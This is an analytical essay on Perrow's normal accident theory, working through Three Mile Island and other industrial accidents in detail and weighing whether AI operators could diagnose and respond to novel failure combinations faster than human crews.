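# Could AI operators overcome the limits of understanding behind normal accidents?

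## Normal accidents and what operators could not understand

A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in a way that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand in time. The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the idea in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his analysis of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow thought such accidents were rare. He called them normal because he believed that the way the parts of certain systems fit together would lead to one sooner or later, however carefully people designed and ran those systems.

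Part of his argument concerns what operators can understand while things are going wrong. An operator is a person, crew or program that watches a running system and acts on it. At Three Mile Island it was a crew of four. It could now be an AI operator, an AI system that monitors, diagnoses or acts on a running system, alone or with people. If normal accidents happen because people notice too little and reason too slowly, an AI that notices more and reasons faster might prevent them. If they happen because of how the system fits together, the AI may not help much, and it adds another part that can fail.

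### Perrow's theory

Charles Perrow (2001), in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, starts by observing that anything in a system can fail: the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers know this and add backups, buffers and alarms, which work well against failures that somebody foresaw. Occasionally, though, two or more failures, perhaps quite small, combine in a way that no designer anticipated and no procedure or training course covered. The combination gets past the safeguards and baffles the operators.

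How exposed a system is to normal accidents depends on two properties. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or unfamiliar sequences. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes the book's description of components interacting "outside the normal production sequence". Perrow's example is a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one part of the process to warm an earlier or later part, so that trouble in one place can surface somewhere that looks unrelated. Other signs he lists are parts that sit close together, feedback loops, controls that do several jobs, indirect information that operators must use to infer a quantity from some other reading, and common-mode connections, through which one cause can disable several supposedly independent parts at once. Perrow calls the opposite a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a failure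 in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

Tight coupling is a lack of slack, the spare time, stock or capacity that lets a disturbance die down before it spreads. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only backups are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or improvise.

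Perrow set the two properties against each other in a chart with four cells.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam: one failed part brings down others, but people can see what happened | A nuclear plant: failures combine out of sight and spread |
| **Loose coupling** | An assembly line: a fault stays where it is and work can wait | A university: surprises are common, but someone can stand in for an absent dean and a bad decision can wait |

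Systems can move between cells. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine that came before it. His pessimism therefore has limits. For systems in the dangerous top right-hand cell, he recommends redesigning them, scaling them back or abandoning them.

The chart goes with a distinction between two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, a part breaks and may cause other parts to fail in a way that people understand. In a system accident, failures interact in a way nobody expected. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, the test is whether the system's designers had anticipated the interaction. Perrow applies this test strictly. He says the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon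 Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. He says component failure accidents are vastly more common.

An AI program that catches worn pumps and skipped inspections could prevent many accidents without preventing any of the kind Perrow called inevitable. A falling accident rate would therefore be welcome, but it would not by itself show that he was wrong.

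Perrow also described a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. But complexity requires local control, because only the people nearest the equipment can make sense of small, odd failures. He found no clear way out, short of a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient. An AI operator with both the overview and the local detail might resolve the dilemma, at least in theory.

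### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The plant's second unit was a pressurized water reactor. In this design the core heats water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Steam generators pass the heat to a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, controls the pressure in the closed loop. The pressurizer has a relief valve on top that opens when the pressure climbs too high, and a block valve that operators can close if the relief valve sticks open.

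At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with the unit running at 97 percent of full power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The probable trigger was water that had leaked into the air lines controlling some valves. This had happened at least twice before, and the company had not fixed it. Within two seconds the turbine shut down. Pressure in the reactor loop rose, the relief valve opened as it should, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. The crew believed, correctly so far, that this was a familiar kind of shutdown. But radioactive decay in the core kept producing heat, about 6 percent of what fission had released, and water still had to carry that heat away.

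Three emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, and fourteen seconds into the accident an operator saw that they were running. He did not see that a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines was keeping water from the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why he missed the other. He lacked only a modest piece of knowledge, that pumps can run without delivering water and so the valves needed checking too. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, found the closed valves about eight minutes in and opened them. Investigators later judged that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, though it distracted the crew from the fault that mattered.

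That fault was in the relief valve, which stuck open thirteen seconds into the accident, when the pressure had fallen far enough for it to close. A lamp on the control panel showed that the power that had opened the valve was off, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the lamp showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position. Reactor water was now draining through a valve that the crew had reason to think was closed.

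About two minutes in, the pressure in the reactor loop dropped sharply, and two high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system, automatically began pouring in about 1,000 gallons a minute. Meanwhile the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and this reading did the most harm. The crew used that level to judge how much water the reactor held, so they believed it was getting too full. They had been trained not to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because pressure then becomes hard to control. At around 4:05 Edward Frederick, the other control room operator, shut off one injection pump and cut the second to under 100 gallons a minute.

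About a minute later the water in the reactor reached its boiling point. Steam bubbles formed and pushed water up into the pressurizer, raising its level further. The crew took this as more evidence that the reactor was full and began to drain water off. To read the gauge correctly, they would have had to know that the pressurizer can be full while the core below it is emptying. Stephen Hanauer's *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (1982), a review of the lessons of the accident, lists this misreading among eight human errors in the sequence, three of which came before the first pump stopped.

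A hundred alarms went off within minutes during all this. Faust later told the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." He said it was not giving the crew useful information.

The crew then got better clues, but each had an innocent explanation. The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But that pipe usually ran hot because some valve had been leaking slightly for a while, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 198°F. He attributed the new readings, which he recalled as around 230°F, to heat left over from the relief valve's brief opening. The recorded data reach 285°F. At 4:11 an alarm showed high water in the sump of the containment building, the thick-walled structure around the reactor. At 4:20 neutron instruments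 gave an unusually high count, a sign of steam in the core. The temperature and pressure inside the building were also rising, and the crew responded by switching on fans and cooling equipment. Frederick did not know where the sump water was coming from, so he recommended turning off the sump pumps in case the water was radioactive, a sensible precaution that did not stop the leak. Together these readings pointed to a loss of coolant, but the crew considered them one at a time.

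George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 and saw at once that something was strange. He had never known the pressurizer level to be so high while the pressure was low, and he could not explain it. Soon after 5:00, the four large pumps that circulated the reactor's cooling water began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew saw the vibration and feared it would damage the pumps and piping. Following their training, they switched off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. By about 6:00, some of the fuel rods had ruptured.

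At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened, someone closed the block valve. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. Perrow credits the insight of a new arrival. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's supplier at the site, said that he had asked about the valve in a telephone call shortly after 6:00. Frederick testified on one occasion that a supervisor from the incoming shift suggested closing it, and on another that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. If they closed it for that reason, the leak ended without anyone having diagnosed it. The crew's later actions are consistent with this, since they did not turn the injection pumps back up for almost another hour, while as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water. More than half of the core melted.

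### What a better operator would have needed

The accident would have been little more than an inconvenience if the relief valve had closed, if the crew had closed the block valve early, or if they had left the injection pumps alone. They intervened with the pumps within five minutes, and quicker thinking might have helped there. But they could have reversed that decision at any point in the next hour or more, probably in time to save the core. Speed was therefore not the only limit, and perhaps not the main one. The system had some slack, but the crew could not use it because they did not know they needed it.

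In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) make a strong case that the operators lacked information. They built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew from that morning walk through the first 150 minutes of the accident. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The plant's operators had altered about 800 labels to make them usable. Only 5 percent of training time was spent on simulators, although diagnosis was the skill that operators most needed. The written procedures were "grossly deficient" as a help in diagnosing the stuck valve. Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from equipment design, the presentation of information, procedures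 and training, and not from deficiencies in the operators. Engineers and managers can improve all four, and the displays that regulators required after the accident were one attempt to do so.

A display helps only if someone knows what to put on it. Perrow points out that the plant's designers had not imagined that steam in the reactor could give the crew misleading information. A computer aid built in 1978 from the designers' analysis might well have applied the same rule that misled the operators, only faster. The accident was partly a novel failure combination, meaning a set of faults acting together that appears in neither the designers' analysis nor the data used to build a diagnostic system. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The crew would have coped easily with any one of them alone.

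Carter's commission also concluded that "an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable", but it based this on deficiencies in training, procedures, control room design and learning from earlier incidents, all of which can be corrected. Perrow thought such accidents would remain inevitable even after those corrections, because in his classic system accident nobody does anything seriously wrong. Three Mile Island is an awkward main example of this, since the plant had an unrepaired leak and mislabelled panels. Perrow himself says that people in the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he thought that trying harder would not have been enough.

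So it seems likely that an operator who knew the valve's true position, or who understood what boiling does to the pressurizer level, would have interrupted the accident. It is much harder to say whether the same holds for complex, tightly coupled systems in general. One accident that is easy to solve in hindsight is weak evidence about the next, because preventing the next one may require a fact that no sensor measures and no training data contain. Whether the limit lies in the operator's mind or in the system is also disputed, and *Beyond Normal Accidents* criticizes the theory as "unnecessarily pessimistic".

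The theoretical dispute comes first, along with the question of whether faster reactions loosen a tightly coupled system or tighten it further, because these determine what an AI operator would have to achieve. The next evidence is the record of the computer aids that reactor crews have used since 1979, followed by controlled experiments comparing crews with and without such aids. Tests of diagnostic algorithms on unfamiliar faults, and of language-model agents in the operator's role, come closest to the novel combination that defeated the crew. Simulation can be used to search for such combinations before they occur. Incidents with automation in service, and measurements of how often different AI systems make the same mistake, help show what an AI operator would add to the system it is supposed to watch.

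## Is the limit in the operator's mind or in the system?

Perrow's writing supports placing the limit either in the operator's mind or in the system. The ambiguity mattered little in 1984, when nobody could give a plant an operator with a much better mind, but any argument about AI operators depends on which answer is right.

### Two readings of Perrow

On the cognitive reading, accidents happen because people cannot grasp the interactions in time. Perrow says in *Normal Accidents* that the interactions are generally "incomprehensible" for some critical period. Operators often cannot see them at all, and when they can, they may not believe them. In an earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he says that operators instead assume something else is happening that they do understand, and act on that. An operator testified that when the instruments showed a sudden spike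 in pressure, the crew "kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument fault. This was a reasonable guess, because some instruments were faulty that day.

Trainers had prepared the crew only for accidents that the designers had planned for, which generally had one main cause. Perrow thought they could do little more, because the number of possible accidents with several causes is nearly limitless and grows with the size and complexity of the plant. He called protection against all of them "humanly impossible", which leaves open whether an AI could provide it.

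On the structural reading, the interactions and the lack of slack cause the accident no matter who is monitoring the system. Perrow writes in the book that the tendency of failures to interact is "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". *High-reliability organizations*, a post on the Understanding Society blog, also quotes the book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." The 1981 article says that normal accidents cannot be prevented. In 2001, Perrow admitted that he had developed the cognitive side of the theory less than the structural side.

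The two readings can be partly reconciled, because the cognitive reading is strongest on complexity and the structural reading is strongest on coupling. Perrow defines interactive complexity partly by what people find hidden or unfamiliar, and he lists "limited understanding" among the marks of a complex system. A system could therefore become less complex, in his sense, because its operator had learned more about it, without any physical change to the system. Coupling does not depend on the operator in this way. For example, the rate at which an uncovered reactor core heats up is the same whoever is watching.

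*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies the theory to aviation, objects to the structural reading on the grounds that complexity and coupling are conditions, which cannot produce an accident without some event to trigger it. An operator's actions are among those events, so the operator still has a role even in a thoroughly structural account.

Perrow wrote little about machines as operators. The most telling passage concerns a chemical plant that had suffered a catastrophic failure during start-up. The procedure told operators to lower the fuel pressure in a furnace and watch the temperature of the gas leaving it, on the assumption that the temperature would follow the pressure. Over part of the range it did not, because any fuel beyond what the air supply could burn passed unburned into a later section and the gas temperature stayed the same. An engineer from the plant concluded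 that if a system was so complex that it needed "superhuman operators" to keep it within safe limits, it should be modified. Perrow italicized "superhuman operators", but neither he nor the engineer was considering whether someone might one day supply them.

Perrow also describes a long-running dispute over automation in the space program. One side wants the people closest to a disturbance to deal with it. The other side, which includes many engineers, argues that those people cannot act fast enough, or with enough understanding, and that designers should give machines as many tasks as possible. Perrow takes the engineers' view seriously, because much of the complexity that could cause emergencies in the early crewed flights came from keeping an astronaut alive and getting him back. A spacecraft without one would have been simpler. But this argument for automation works only where removing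 the people also removes a lot of equipment, and removing a power plant's crew would eliminate little more than the control room.

### A perfect diagnostician

Suppose an operator always drew the best conclusion its readings allowed, immediately, and never got tired or attached to a theory. No person or AI system is like this, but imagining one lets us separate what better thinking could and could not do. How much this operator could achieve depends on the situation.

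**The reading it needs may not exist.** The relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island shows how this works. After the control system told the valve to close, the valve was either shut or stuck open, and the diagnostician wants to know which. Bayes' rule gives the effect of looking at the lamp:

odds that the valve is open, after looking = odds before looking × P(lamp off | valve open) ÷ P(lamp off | valve shut)

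The lamp showed only the command sent to the valve. After a command to close, a working lamp would be off whether the valve was open or closed. The probability of seeing it off is therefore 1 in both cases, and seeing it off does not change the odds that the valve is open. No amount of intelligence can infer the valve's position from that lamp. The company had installed it after the same valve failed once before, as a cheap way to let operators know what the valve was doing.

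A perfect diagnostician would have made better use of the other evidence. It would have trusted the valve less from the start, because valves of that type had failed at least eleven times at other plants. It would then have combined the clues that the crew considered one at a time: the hot pipe below the valve, the falling pressure and the water in the containment sump. No instrument measured the water level in the core, but the water's temperature and pressure show whether it is boiling. Taken together, the readings in the control room were probably enough to distinguish the two states within the first half hour, even though the lamp alone was not.

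Perrow recounts a purer example. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was travelling up the Mississippi when it grazed a sunken wreck that was closer to the surface than the charts showed. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew had felt only a slight jar. From the bridge, the gash would have been indistinguishable from a harmless scrape, so even a perfect diagnostician could only have said that it did not know and asked somebody to go below and look.

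Recognizing that a reading is ambiguous is still useful, because it leads people to look for another one. Perrow describes a faulty 46-cent computer chip that made the North American air defense command's equipment report incoming missiles. The equipment constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the chip changed the zero to a two. Officers could not tell from the message alone whether it came from an attack or a broken chip. But satellites and radar showed no launches, and when the alarm recurred three days later, officers dismissed it in less than three minutes. The command then installed monitors to show what its equipment was actually sending. Perrow compares the earlier lack of monitors to the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed only the signal sent to the valve, and the remedy in both cases was a better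 measurement.

**An AI operator may know the state of the system and have nothing useful left to do.** In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* took a shortcut through the Scilly Isles at full speed. Fishing boats delayed his turn, and when he took his next bearing he realized he had gone too far. He ordered the wheel hard left, but the ship was still on automatic steering, so nothing happened. By the time he had switched to manual it was too late, and the ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. By then he knew where he was and what to do, but better diagnosis would have helped him six minutes earlier. It would also have helped earlier on in many other accidents that look hopeless by the end.

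Sometimes operators have no earlier chance to intervene, or the equipment leaves them no way to act. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Three valves that could have contained the release could not be operated remotely, and the fire kept people from reaching them, so knowing which valves to close did not help. The structural reading, that the limit is in the system, is strongest here because the system's designers had already determined what an operator could do.

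**The AI operator may know the plant's state, and an action may work.** Three Mile Island was in this situation for at least an hour, and an earlier incident suggests how much a correct diagnosis could have helped. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same supplier. The crew made the same mistake and cut back the injection pumps, but they soon found the valve and bypassed it, and the core was unharmed. The comparison is imperfect because Davis-Besse was running at about 9 percent of capacity and so had much less heat to remove. Still, it shows that operators could recover from the same fault and the same error once they understood what was wrong.

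**An AI operator's own action may start a new interaction.** At Moerdijk, staff had replaced a reactor's catalyst, the pellets that speed up the chemical reaction, and were warming the reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets, which everyone had believed impossible, and produced gas. The liquid in a connected vessel then rose above its limit, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses that the protective devices worked as their designers intended.

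A perfect diagnostician could have avoided this only if its model of the plant included the reaction. The company's scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the test. A program built on the accepted chemistry would have been wrong for the same reason as the staff. But similar incidents had happened at other Shell sites, so an AI that searched the company's records might have found the missing fact.

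After the Three Mile Island accident, operators of similar plants were told to leave the injection pumps running. Perrow reports that within months this proved dangerous at another plant, and that the instructions then moved back towards the earlier ones. The right action depends on the kind of leak, and a crew may have to choose before anyone can know which kind it is. A perfect diagnostician would choose better, but still under uncertainty.

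Perrow did not sort his accidents in this way, so we don't know what share of them a better mind would have prevented. An accident can also move from one of these situations to another as it develops. At Moerdijk, the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots forming inside it, then the protective system trapped the gas, and at the end nobody could reach the valves.

### One mind with the whole picture

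An AI operator might seem most helpful with Perrow's dilemma about authority, in which tight coupling calls for central control but complexity calls for local judgement. Perrow reports in *Accidents, Normal* that risky systems mostly erred towards centralization, which designers and managers tend to prefer, though he granted that immediate central responses had advantages.

Perrow's dilemma rests largely on human limitations. One person cannot watch every gauge, and it takes time to explain something odd in one part of the plant to someone higher up. A program that reads every sensor several times a second and can operate any valve does not have to explain what it detects to another operator. If the sensor data contain the relevant facts, a single AI could well have both the overview and the local detail, and the dilemma would disappear.

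But much local knowledge never reaches a sensor. At Three Mile Island, a technician spilled part of a water sample on his hands, and the staff learned that the sample was not radioactive when his colleagues checked him for exposure. A single mind also has only one interpretation of events. Most accounts credit the suggestion to close the block valve to someone who had not spent the previous two hours relying on the crew's explanation. A lone AI operator would have no newcomer to offer a different interpretation unless its designers provided an equivalent.

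The operator's goals also matter. Crews feared filling the pressurizer partly because it could damage equipment and partly because, as Perrow explains, it kept the reactor out of service for a long time, during which the company had to buy electricity elsewhere. An AI operator told to put avoiding a full pressurizer above almost everything else might have cut back the injection pumps just as the crew did, and sooner. It would also have had to deal with the same leaking valve, since the decision to run the plant with the leak was made before the accident.

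The same holds on a larger scale in the space shuttle program. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed shuttle flights to go ahead despite unresolved problems in the most critical components. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, managers gave staff screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline. Budgets and political pressure shaped all this, and an AI in mission control would have had to work under the same waivers. An AI in the control loop could therefore ease the conflict over who acts during an emergency, but the organization would still control goals, maintenance and money, and it has often created the conditions for the emergency.

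One possible answer is to let the AI stop the operation when it detects trouble. Dulac and colleagues note that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing, but cannot order one. In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich proposes giving AI systems a similar power to halt operations. This works well where stopping is safe, as on a carrier, where a pilot whose landing is called off can usually fly round and try again. Stopping did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, where the reactor shut down within eight seconds and everything that went badly wrong happened afterwards.

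### Accounts that put the limit elsewhere

Some of Perrow's critics think the trouble started long before the operators had to understand what was happening. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) contrasts Perrow's theory with an explanation based on management failures, especially failures to pass on and act on warnings. Perrow's own 1981 article contains much of the evidence for this explanation. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had written a report describing almost exactly how such an accident would unfold, including the operators' mistake with the injection pumps. The report reached the NRC in November 1977 and the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, in April 1978. The supplier took nine months to reply that it had already considered these matters. Meanwhile, some of its own engineers, alarmed by the incident at Davis-Besse, wanted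 to warn every plant with the same equipment. Their memo went to the customer service department and stalled there.

Perrow answers that warnings are easy to recognize afterwards. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and nobody had a reasonable way of analysing them. The memo stalled with a manager who said it had a low priority, behind work that new safety standards required of his office. Perrow thinks the manager was right, and that everyone at the supplier did what they were supposed to do.

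This part of Perrow's defense is weaker now, because a current language model could read 2,000 reports in an afternoon and pick out the ones describing a relief valve stuck open while the pressurizer level rises. If Hopkins is right, AI may do more good in an engineering office a year before the accident than in the control room during it. However, a program that found the memo would also have found that the supplier's experts disagreed about it, and that some feared its advice would cause the pressurizer to fill. Someone would also have had to act on the findings despite having other work to do.

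Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further than Hopkins in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They say that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Challenger well beforehand, but that social, political and economic factors kept them from acting. They call it a misconception that such disasters come from inherently unforeseeable interactions. Their claim seems too strong as a general rule. Michelson foresaw the interaction in the reactor, but it is hard to see who could have foreseen how oil would travel through the *Dauntless Colocotronis*.

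People who know about a hazard may stop seeing it as one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains this using a concept from Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who studied the Challenger launch decision. She found that an organization can gradually come to accept a practice that breaks its own safety rules because nothing bad has happened yet. Barkett and colleagues interpret Three Mile Island as the result of years of small anomalies that staff handled with informal workarounds, and offer this as a complement to Perrow's theory. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster.

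They apply the idea to companies that develop AI, but it also applies to AI in a control room. A diagnostic program often learns what is normal from a plant's own records. If it had been trained on the records of Three Mile Island's second unit in early 1979, it would have learned that the pipe below the relief valve is usually hot, as the shift supervisor had. Designers can reduce the problem by training the program on records from other plants or by giving it the limits in the written procedures, but they have to know that the plant's records contain a bad habit.

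Research on high-reliability organizations starts from the opposite observation, that some dangerous operations hardly ever go wrong. In the 1980s and 1990s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations to find out why. Dietterich lists five practices from this research: a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to settle on simple explanations, close attention to current operations, practice at improvising, and leaving decisions to whoever has the expertise. He suggests building AI systems that follow the same principles, for example by combining several different models so that one model's error does less harm. He also says nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable.

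In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), the psychologist Karl Weick used the principle of requisite variety from cybernetics, which holds that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it has to deal with. Weick argued that people who run complex systems have accidents because they are not complex enough themselves to sense and anticipate the problems. He thought that teams of people with different experience who talk to one another a lot could make up some of the difference. This is the most hopeful version of the view that the limit is in the operator's mind. An AI operator that had studied thousands of plants would be an obvious way to add variety, but replacing a varied team with one program that always looked at the data in the same way might reduce it.

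Dulac and colleagues doubt that high-reliability research answers Perrow. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, with the sky divided into sectors that hardly interact. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The high-reliability researchers themselves described the staff as knowing almost everything technical about their work, which rules out interactive complexity almost by definition. On this view, people succeeded at running systems that Perrow never thought were doomed.

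The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories on a harder case, the accidents and near misses of the US nuclear weapons system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found high-reliability theory inadequate and added two things to Perrow's account. One is that people and organizations reason within narrow limits, which an AI might widen. The other is that groups inside an organization pursue their own interests, which in the nuclear system made training ineffective and distorted the lessons that people drew from accidents. Such groups also write the accident reports that an AI might learn from.

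Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks mind versus system is a false choice. She treats safety as a control problem. Any controller, human or automated, acts on a model of the process it controls and updates that model from feedback. Accidents can happen when the model does not match the process, either because it was wrong from the start or because the feedback was wrong, missing or late. Three Mile Island fits this well, since the crew believed the valve was shut and the lamp gave them no reason to think otherwise. The limit was in the connection between the crew's understanding and the plant, and engineers can improve that connection.

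Leveson is therefore more optimistic than Perrow about what careful design can achieve. Dulac and colleagues point out that designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. They also complain that Perrow considered only redundancy, meaning backup parts, as a way to make systems safer. This is a little unfair, because he also recommended making systems simpler and more loosely coupled, much as they do. They disagree with him mainly about how often engineers can do this at an acceptable cost.

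But Leveson says that introducing AI into process control will make operators' existing problems worse. Operators now mostly supervise automated controllers, which is harder mental work than following a procedure, and they make mistakes because they are confused about what state the system is in. Leveson gives no evidence for her prediction, but it follows from her theory if a person remains in charge, because that person needs an accurate model of the AI as well as of the plant.

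The sociologist John Downer defends the idea of inevitable accidents on different grounds. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), he describes "epistemic accidents", which happen because a technical belief that engineers had good reasons to hold turns out to be false. His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that in 1988 lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight after many small fatigue cracks joined up. Official investigators blamed the airline's inspections. Downer argues that the deeper cause was a mistaken understanding of how the fuselage would fail, and that no finite set of tests can rule out every such mistake. Epistemic accidents can happen without complexity or tight coupling. They are more likely with new technology, and engineers can learn from each one, because the same false belief would cause the same failure again.

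If Downer is right, part of the limit lies in what anybody knows, and an AI operator that learned physics and chemistry from engineers will share their false beliefs. With the right readings, it could still notice that a plant is not behaving as those beliefs predict, even if it could not say why. At Moerdijk, the control system did not show the operators how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming up too slowly and added more heat.

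## Does faster response loosen or tighten coupling?

An AI operator cannot change how fast an uncovered reactor core heats up, but it could spend less of the available time thinking. Perrow defined tight coupling largely as having no time to wait, so the same system might be more loosely coupled for a faster operator. That depends on how the saved minutes are used and on who else is acting on the system at the same time.

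### The time budget

Let the time available be the interval from the first sign of trouble to the point where damage becomes irreversible. The slack is whatever remains after the necessary steps:

slack = time available − (detect + diagnose + decide + act + plant response)

Plant response is the time the plant takes to become safe after someone moves a switch, as pumps speed up and tanks fill. If the slack is negative, the damage happens even if everyone does the right thing.

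In the late 1970s American engineers began drafting a design standard, called N660, that used a similar subtraction to decide which safety actions to automate. As Krois and Haas (1985) explain in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, the designer starts with the time in which the safety function must be complete, then subtracts the equipment and process delays and the time before the first alarm. If the time left for the crew is long enough, the designer may leave the action to them, and otherwise must automate it. The draft allowed the crew 5, 10 or 20 minutes to get started, depending on how severe and rare the event was, plus at least 45 seconds for each control they had to move.

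In an invented example, a leak would uncover the core after 40 minutes, the alarm sounds after one minute, and the pumps need six minutes to restore the water level, which leaves 33 minutes for the response. For an event in its middle category with four controls to move, the draft requires 10 + 4 × 0.75 = 13 minutes, so the crew has 20 minutes to spare. If a larger leak would uncover the core in 12 minutes, only five minutes remain for the response and the designer has to automate it. An AI that needed ten seconds to diagnose that leak and ten more to move the controls would have four minutes and 40 seconds to spare. If the leak would uncover the core in five minutes, no operator could prevent it, because the pumps alone need six.

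AI can detect problems, diagnose them and decide what to do faster, and can also act faster where the valves have motors. Physics and equipment determine how quickly the plant responds and largely determine how much time is available, though an operator can shorten that time by doing the wrong thing.

The time a faster response could save depends on the fault. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reports an experiment in which 24 teams of mostly licensed operators faced ten malfunctions in a full-scale simulator of a boiling water reactor. The researchers measured the time from the first signal, usually an alarm, to the first significant corrective action. The average (a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of a few very slow teams) ranged from 7 seconds for damaged fuel to 185 seconds for a loss of vacuum in the condenser.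 They estimated that 95 percent of teams would respond within about a minute to six of the malfunctions, and within six and a half minutes to the one with the slowest responses.

The severity of the event did not explain the differences in response time. Operators reacted quickly when the alarms were clear and the response was obvious. They took 89 seconds on average to respond to a relief valve that failed open, much like the one at Three Mile Island, partly because someone had to leave the main control panels and read a temperature recorder on a back panel. An AI connected to that recorder would avoid this delay.

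These operators expected something to go wrong, and they had written procedures for every fault. The measured time also ended at their first significant action, whether or not they fully understood the problem. For trained faults, AI could therefore save a few minutes at most. At Three Mile Island it might have saved two hours, but that accident involved a novel combination of failures, where it's least certain that AI would get the right answer.

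The subtraction also treats the steps as happening once and in order, but Beare and colleagues point out that operators often act on symptoms before they have a full diagnosis, and use the plant's reaction to work out what is wrong. The plant's response time must then be subtracted once for each attempt. If each attempt takes six minutes to show a result, 33 minutes is enough for only five attempts, however fast the operator thinks.

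The time available also isn't constant. *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984) describes a computer model of operators responding to emergencies, which represents the plant as a simple delay between the malfunction and the moment the plant exceeds its safety limits. A real crew can shorten that delay, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the injection pumps. A quick wrong response can reduce the time available by more than a slow correct one would increase it.

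### How long operators may wait

Regulators now mostly expect crews to have more time than the draft standard gave them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a reactor to need no human action for about 30 minutes after its safety systems start. Its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), cites International Atomic Energy Agency guidance suggesting 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. Western European regulators also use 30 minutes, but they count from the initiating event, while ONR counts from when operators receive an indication of it. Automatic equipment has to handle anything that needs a faster response. In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) gives methods for calculating and validating such time limits.

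ONR admits that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Its reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes immediately after an event, when they face many alarms and do not yet know what is going on. In a 1982 assessment, summarized in the NRC's *Item B-17*, NRC staff assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000. The staff said that the uncertainties in the analysis were very large. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements.

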